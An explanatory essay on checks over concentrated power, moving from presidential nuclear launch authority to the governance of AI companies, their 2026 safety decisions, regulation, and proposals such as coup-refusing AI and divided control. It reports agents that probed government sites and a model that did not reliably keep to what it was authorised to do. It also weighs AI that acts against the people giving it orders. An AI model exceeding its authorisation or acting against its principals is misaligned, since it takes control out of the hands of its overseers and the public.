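The president's power over nuclear weapons began as a restraint. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons* (2025), Harry Truman ordered a halt to atomic bombing the day after Nagasaki because the thought of killing another 100,000 people horrified him. Early bombs had no locks, so anyone who had one could set it off. Truman said he did not want "some dashing lieutenant colonel" to decide when to drop one, and a 1948 official policy reserved that decision for the president.

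Defenders now cite the need for speed instead. A missile from Russia would take about thirty minutes to arrive, leaving the president only a few minutes to decide, and Congress could not meet in time. If an enemy thought the United States might fail to respond, the threat of retaliation would deter it less.

Military officers are a weak check on the president's power to order a nuclear launch. The Congressional Research Service explains that they can advise the president but must carry out his order. They have a duty to refuse an illegal order, but only a few senior officers would know enough to judge whether it was illegal, and the crews in the missile silos would not know why it had been given. In 1974 the defence secretary, James Schlesinger, was so worried by Richard Nixon's behaviour that he told officers to check any launch order with him or Henry Kissinger. General Mark Milley gave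 similar instructions near the end of Donald Trump's first term. The officers had no legal duty to follow either man's instructions.

Most proposals for reform concern nuclear first strikes, where there is usually time to consult someone. A bill quoted in Sirota's *How To Stop Trump From Blowing Up The World* would bar spending on a first strike unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised the strike. Common Dreams' *How to Get Mad King Trump's Tiny Fingers Off the Nuclear Button* reports that sponsors reintroduced the bill in January 2025 with 33 co-sponsors, but that no committee had held a hearing on it. In 2017, the legal scholar Matthew Waxman and the political scientist Richard Betts suggested a quicker check, in which the defence secretary would certify that a first-strike order was genuine and the attorney general would certify that it was legal.

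Others want the United States to promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Dumbacher points out in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* that allies who rely on American protection would object to tighter limits on when the United States might use these weapons. She also describes a proposal called "decide under attack", in which the president could order retaliation but delay it for some hours in case the warning was false. She doubts that the military would accept this, because it might weaken deterrence. The argument revived during the war with Iran, when Slovic and McDermott (2026) warned in *Why Congress and senior officials must deny Trump a 'nuclear escape'* that the war had raised the risk of an unwise strike.

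No US president has used a nuclear weapon since 1945, although every one of them could have. This is some evidence that people with enormous power over a single decision can choose not to use it. But even with a 1% chance of use every year, there would have been a 44% chance of no use in 81 years. Presidents also had to fear retaliation and the voters, while someone with much better AI than everyone else might not have to fear either.

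Most decisions about AI allow more time than a retaliatory strike does. Training a large system takes weeks or months, and a company can delay a release. The urgent decision is usually to switch something off, so it would make sense to let one person stop a system but require several people to start or release one.

### Who can dismiss the heads of AI companies

| Company | Head | Who can dismiss him |
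|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Sam Altman | The board, whose members the OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit, appoints and can remove |
| Anthropic | Dario Amodei | The board, most of whose members an independent trust elects and can remove |
| Google DeepMind | Demis Hassabis | The management of Alphabet, Google's parent company |
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | Nobody, unless he votes for it |
| xAI | Elon Musk | Nobody, unless he votes for it |

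On 17 November 2023, four of the six directors on OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, the chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had the legal power to do so, and their duty was to OpenAI's mission, not to investors. But Microsoft, the largest investor, offered to hire Altman and anyone who followed him, and more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them were also about to sell shares in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion and might have collapsed without him. Altman was back within five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

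OpenAI's directors could remove Altman, but they could not run the company without its staff, who protected him. Altman needed the staff's cooperation too, so they might equally have protected the public by refusing to cooperate if he had ordered something terrible. The staff will lose this power if AI comes to do most of the research.

OpenAI reorganised in October 2025 as a public benefit corporation, a company that must balance profit against a stated public purpose. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation can stop the company from releasing a model. The attorneys general of California and Delaware also obtained written promises about safety before allowing the reorganisation, and could sue if OpenAI broke them. But most of the Foundation's directors also sat on the company's board when it reorganised, so the two boards were not very independent of each other.

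Anthropic went public on 19 November 2026 with a more elaborate arrangement. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that the company has five classes of common stock, only one of them for sale. According to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), the Long-Term Benefit Trust holds a single share that elects four of the seven directors. The seven founders jointly hold another share, which carries 50.1% of the votes on most other matters, including the election of the other three directors. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* adds that each remaining founder has one vote on how to use that share. Four founders who agree can therefore outvote all the public shareholders on those matters.

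The trust can't dismiss Amodei directly, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains. It would have to replace directors until a majority was willing to dismiss him. Its trustees are supposed to have no financial interest in the company, which gives them one less reason to protect him. But it also means they lack the kind of stake that made English bondholders fight for repayment, so a lot depends on how much they care about the mission and know about the work.

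It is also unclear who would prevail if the trust came into conflict with Anthropic's founders and employees. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) reads the company's filing for investors as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. If he is right, they could reverse a decision to remove Amodei, much as OpenAI's staff did for Altman, except that Anthropic's rules would allow it. Mowshowitz also thinks the trust looks better suited to ordinary corporate governance than to AI safety.

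KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that the founders have planned for their own departure. Once most of them have left and their special share has lapsed, directors will serve three-year terms, with only about a third up for election each year. Madison wanted much the same for the Senate, for a similar reason. But staggered terms were also once a common defence against hostile takeovers, so they could again make it easier for managers to avoid hard decisions.

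Zuckerberg has about 61% of the votes at Meta with roughly 13% of the shares. Shareholders have repeatedly proposed giving every share one vote, and he has voted the proposals down. Musk controls a majority of the votes at SpaceX, which bought xAI in February 2026. xAI began as a benefit corporation, like Anthropic, but gave up that status in 2024.

Hassabis is the easiest of the five to overrule because he has an employer. DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating for a legal structure that would limit Google's control over their work, but the talks failed in 2021. Hassabis answers to Alphabet's managers, who answer to Larry Page and Sergey Brin. Page and Brin together hold just over half of Alphabet's votes, so they are no easier to overrule than Zuckerberg.

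### What the companies did in 2026

A leader who looks far ahead should be willing to give up sales now for a safer product later. Several decisions in 2026 tested this.

In February, Anthropic dropped its pledge to stop developing more powerful systems if it did not have adequate safeguards for them. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Competition explains this change better than a change of character or a missing trust does. The new rule explicitly refers to competitors, the same founders ran Anthropic before and after the change, and the trust existed throughout.

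If every company adopts a rule like this and none has a significant lead, none will pause, however dangerous their systems have become.

OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August after a safety incident, and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August, according to its own account in *Path to Astra* (2026). After another incident in September, it paused most other work with its most capable models, the Associated Press (2026) reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*. Reuters (2026) reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* that OpenAI had also given up a planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests in which the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do.

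These decisions delayed OpenAI while rivals were close behind, so competition does not make every pause impossible. They are weaker evidence of a long time horizon. Even a company that cared only about next year's profits would hesitate to sell a model that ignored its instructions, because customers would sue or leave. The pauses also came after something had gone wrong, and OpenAI's own leaders chose them. They show that the leaders were willing to stop for weeks, but not that anyone could have forced them to.

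In September, Amodei went further in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), proposing that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate how fast it advances, and that governments cooperate on this internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step alone, and Altman promised to match it. Mowshowitz interprets the investor document to mean that Anthropic won't slow down unless the rest of the industry does too. He also thinks it means that Anthropic will lose to its rivals if it doesn't succeed in using AI to improve AI, the process that many people want to slow.

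On the day of the listing, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that Anthropic's systems were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he said, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. The promise is hard to reconcile with the February change, unless he expects never to have to choose between safety and keeping up. He also recalled losing his father to a disease that later became curable, which is a reason to hurry that someone who looks far ahead can feel strongly.

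Anthropic could afford to pause for a while. The Tech Portal reports that it had $131.8 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and owed $69.8 billion over the next twelve months on its contracts for computing and other things. It could pay that year's bills even if it sold nothing. But the contracts total about $895 billion, and the amount due after the first year equals about twelve years of sales at the third-quarter rate. These long-term commitments require the company to keep growing quickly, which gives its leaders a reason to be impatient.

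### Rivals or missing checks

Competition can shorten a leader's time horizon even when nobody can dismiss him. Suppose a founder has special shares that stop investors from removing him, and a 2% chance each year of losing his position through death or illness. If he is as patient as the rulers in the earlier examples, he values a benefit of 100 in twenty years at about 36. Now add a further 15% chance each year that rivals with better models force his company out of the race and he loses all influence over AI. He then values the same benefit at only about 1.4.

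The five companies provide a rough test of which matters more. In 2026 Zuckerberg, whom nobody can dismiss, and Altman and Amodei, whose boards can dismiss them, all kept developing more capable systems as fast as they thought they could, and all held something back for safety reasons. ETV Bharat (2026) reported in *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* that Zuckerberg had delayed a model while implying that the industry had no need to slow down. If checks on leaders made most of the difference, he should have behaved quite differently from the other two.

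So competition probably did more than the lack of checks to hurry these companies in 2026. But the evidence covers only a few companies over one year. The checks inside OpenAI and Anthropic may also be so weak in practice that all three leaders were in the same position. If so, we can learn little from the similarity about what a strong check would do.

Competition also isn't a substitute for a check on the people who control AI. In Giroud and Mueller's study, it kept managers from wasting their owners' money because customers could go elsewhere. People who might die in an AI accident may not be customers of the company that causes it, and they can't protect themselves by buying from someone else. Companies are also much more likely to lose business to rivals for being slow than for being careless.

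Removing the competition would not solve the problem by itself either. A company with no rivals could wait without falling behind, but its leader might use the time for safety tests or a project of his own, or do little with it. Somebody would still need the power to overrule him, and no other company would have comparable AI to help them do it.

### Who can enforce the outside checks

Governments and outside experts can also restrain these companies, but their powers differ a good deal.

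| Check | Who enforces it | Strongest measure |
|---|---|---|
| European Union's AI Act | European Commission | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and removal of a model from the European market |
| California's SB 53 | State attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | State attorney general | Fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million after that |
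| White House accord | Nobody | Embarrassment |
| Embedded evaluators | The companies that invite them | Whatever the companies agree to |

The European Union's powers are the strongest. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. It can demand documents, run its own tests on a model and order a company to reduce a serious risk. If Anthropic's sales stayed at their third-quarter rate for a year, they would total about $68 billion, and the largest EU fine would be about $2 billion. California's largest fine is $1 million, which is less than eight minutes of sales at that rate.

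The European Commission's main threat is to keep a model off the European market, which matters less for a system that a company uses only for research inside its own offices in California. The most dangerous systems may be internal ones, at least at first, because a company that wanted to seize power, or simply to get far ahead, would have little reason to sell its best model.

The American state laws mostly require companies to publish their safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents. SB 53 also protects employees who report dangers. These laws give the public information, but they let each company write much of its own plan, so an attorney general could more easily punish a company for violating its plan than for having a weak one.

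On 29 September Trump and the heads of six companies, including the five above or their parent companies, signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board committees for safety. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (Associated Press, 2026) described the companies as policing themselves. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it. It may still influence the companies somewhat, because the government buys AI and can make business difficult for a company it dislikes. But the president decides how to use that pressure, and he could use it to make a company safer or to make its AI more obedient to him.

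Embedded evaluators are most useful for finding dangers. Employees may hesitate to tell their boss that his favourite project is dangerous, for the same reasons that kept Mao's officials quiet. An evaluator who doesn't depend on the boss for promotion has less to fear, and would also see systems that the company never sells. But an evaluator without a veto can only warn people, and if the company can remove him at will, he may be careful about whom he warns.

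The essay *Sense-making about extreme power concentration* describes three kinds of checks on power: formal ones such as laws and elections, the spread of money and military force among many people, and people's ability to find out what is happening and tell truth from lies. It argues that losing any of these makes the others easier to remove. European fines, for example, work only while a fined company needs European customers and while officials understand what it is doing. In her interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar worries most about people's ability to understand what is happening. She thinks AI could change things too quickly for the public to follow, or powerful people could deliberately confuse everyone else.

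### AI that refuses orders

One proposal is to train AI systems to refuse to help anyone, including their owners, seize power illegally. Soldiers have sometimes stopped a coup by staying in their barracks, and AI that replaced soldiers could in principle also refuse to take part. In the constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic tells them not to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks.

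Whoever trains an AI system to refuse to help with a coup can later remove that refusal. A founder planning a coup would be unlikely to keep it, and a head of state could demand a version without it for his army. Outsiders would have to check what the company had trained each new version to do. They would also have to look for secret loyalties, which nobody yet knows how to find reliably.

An AI might also help with a plot without recognizing it, because it may see only one small part of the operation. A plotter could ask one copy to list army officers, another to plan fuel deliveries and a third to write a speech. None of these requests is alarming alone. Systems that saw more context would catch more plots, but they would also have to watch more of what everyone does.

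Refusal also carries a risk, because a system that disobeys orders it thinks are illegitimate may be wrong or may have been tricked. It might refuse to help a lawful government put down a real coup. Letting it refuse and report is much safer than letting it act against the people giving orders, since refusal leaves humans to decide what happens next. Hadshar points out that when AI replaces officials, there may be no route for whistleblowing, so somebody would have to create one.

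### Dividing control

The other main proposal is to divide control of the most capable systems so that no one person can change their instructions or start a huge training run. Either action might require approval from several people, such as one each from the company, the government and an independent body.

Suppose there are three such people, and each of them, judging alone, would approve 20% of bad projects and 90% of good ones:

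| Rule | Bad projects approved | Good projects approved |
|---|---|---|
| One person decides | 20% | 90% |
| Two of the three must agree | 10% | 97% |
| All three must agree | 1% | 73% |

Requiring approval from two of the three stops more bad projects and blocks fewer good ones than relying on one person. Requiring all three stops nearly every bad project but also blocks more than a quarter of the good ones. These figures hold only if the three make their mistakes independently. If the company's head chooses all of them, or they all rely on what he tells them, three approvals may be little better than one.

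Critics object that dividing control takes time. A company may need to repair a dangerous fault at once, and waiting for a committee that meets monthly would be less safe. This is a good argument for letting one person stop or repair a system without permission, but a weaker one against requiring approval for a new training run.

The objection about leadership is harder to answer, because slowing a careful company may help a careless one. Suppose a careful company would have a 5% chance of causing a disaster if it reached very powerful AI first, and a careless one would have a 15% chance. Suppose also that the careful company has a 70% chance of getting there first.

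| | Careful company is first | Total risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| No new checks | 70% | 8% |
| Checks on the careful company only, which cut its risk to 3% but slow it down | 50% | 9% |
| Checks on both, which cut their risks to 3% and 9% | 70% | 5% |

Checks on only one company make everyone slightly less safe here, even though they work as intended on that company. Checks on both companies reduce the risk by more than a third. This supports Amodei's view that the industry should slow down together. A voluntary agreement is fragile because a company that leaves gains ground on those that stay. An American law won't be enough either if one of the companies is Chinese.

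The argument is easy to abuse because the head of any company can say that their company is the careful one and the public should therefore leave it alone. An outsider would need to inspect the companies to know which were telling the truth.
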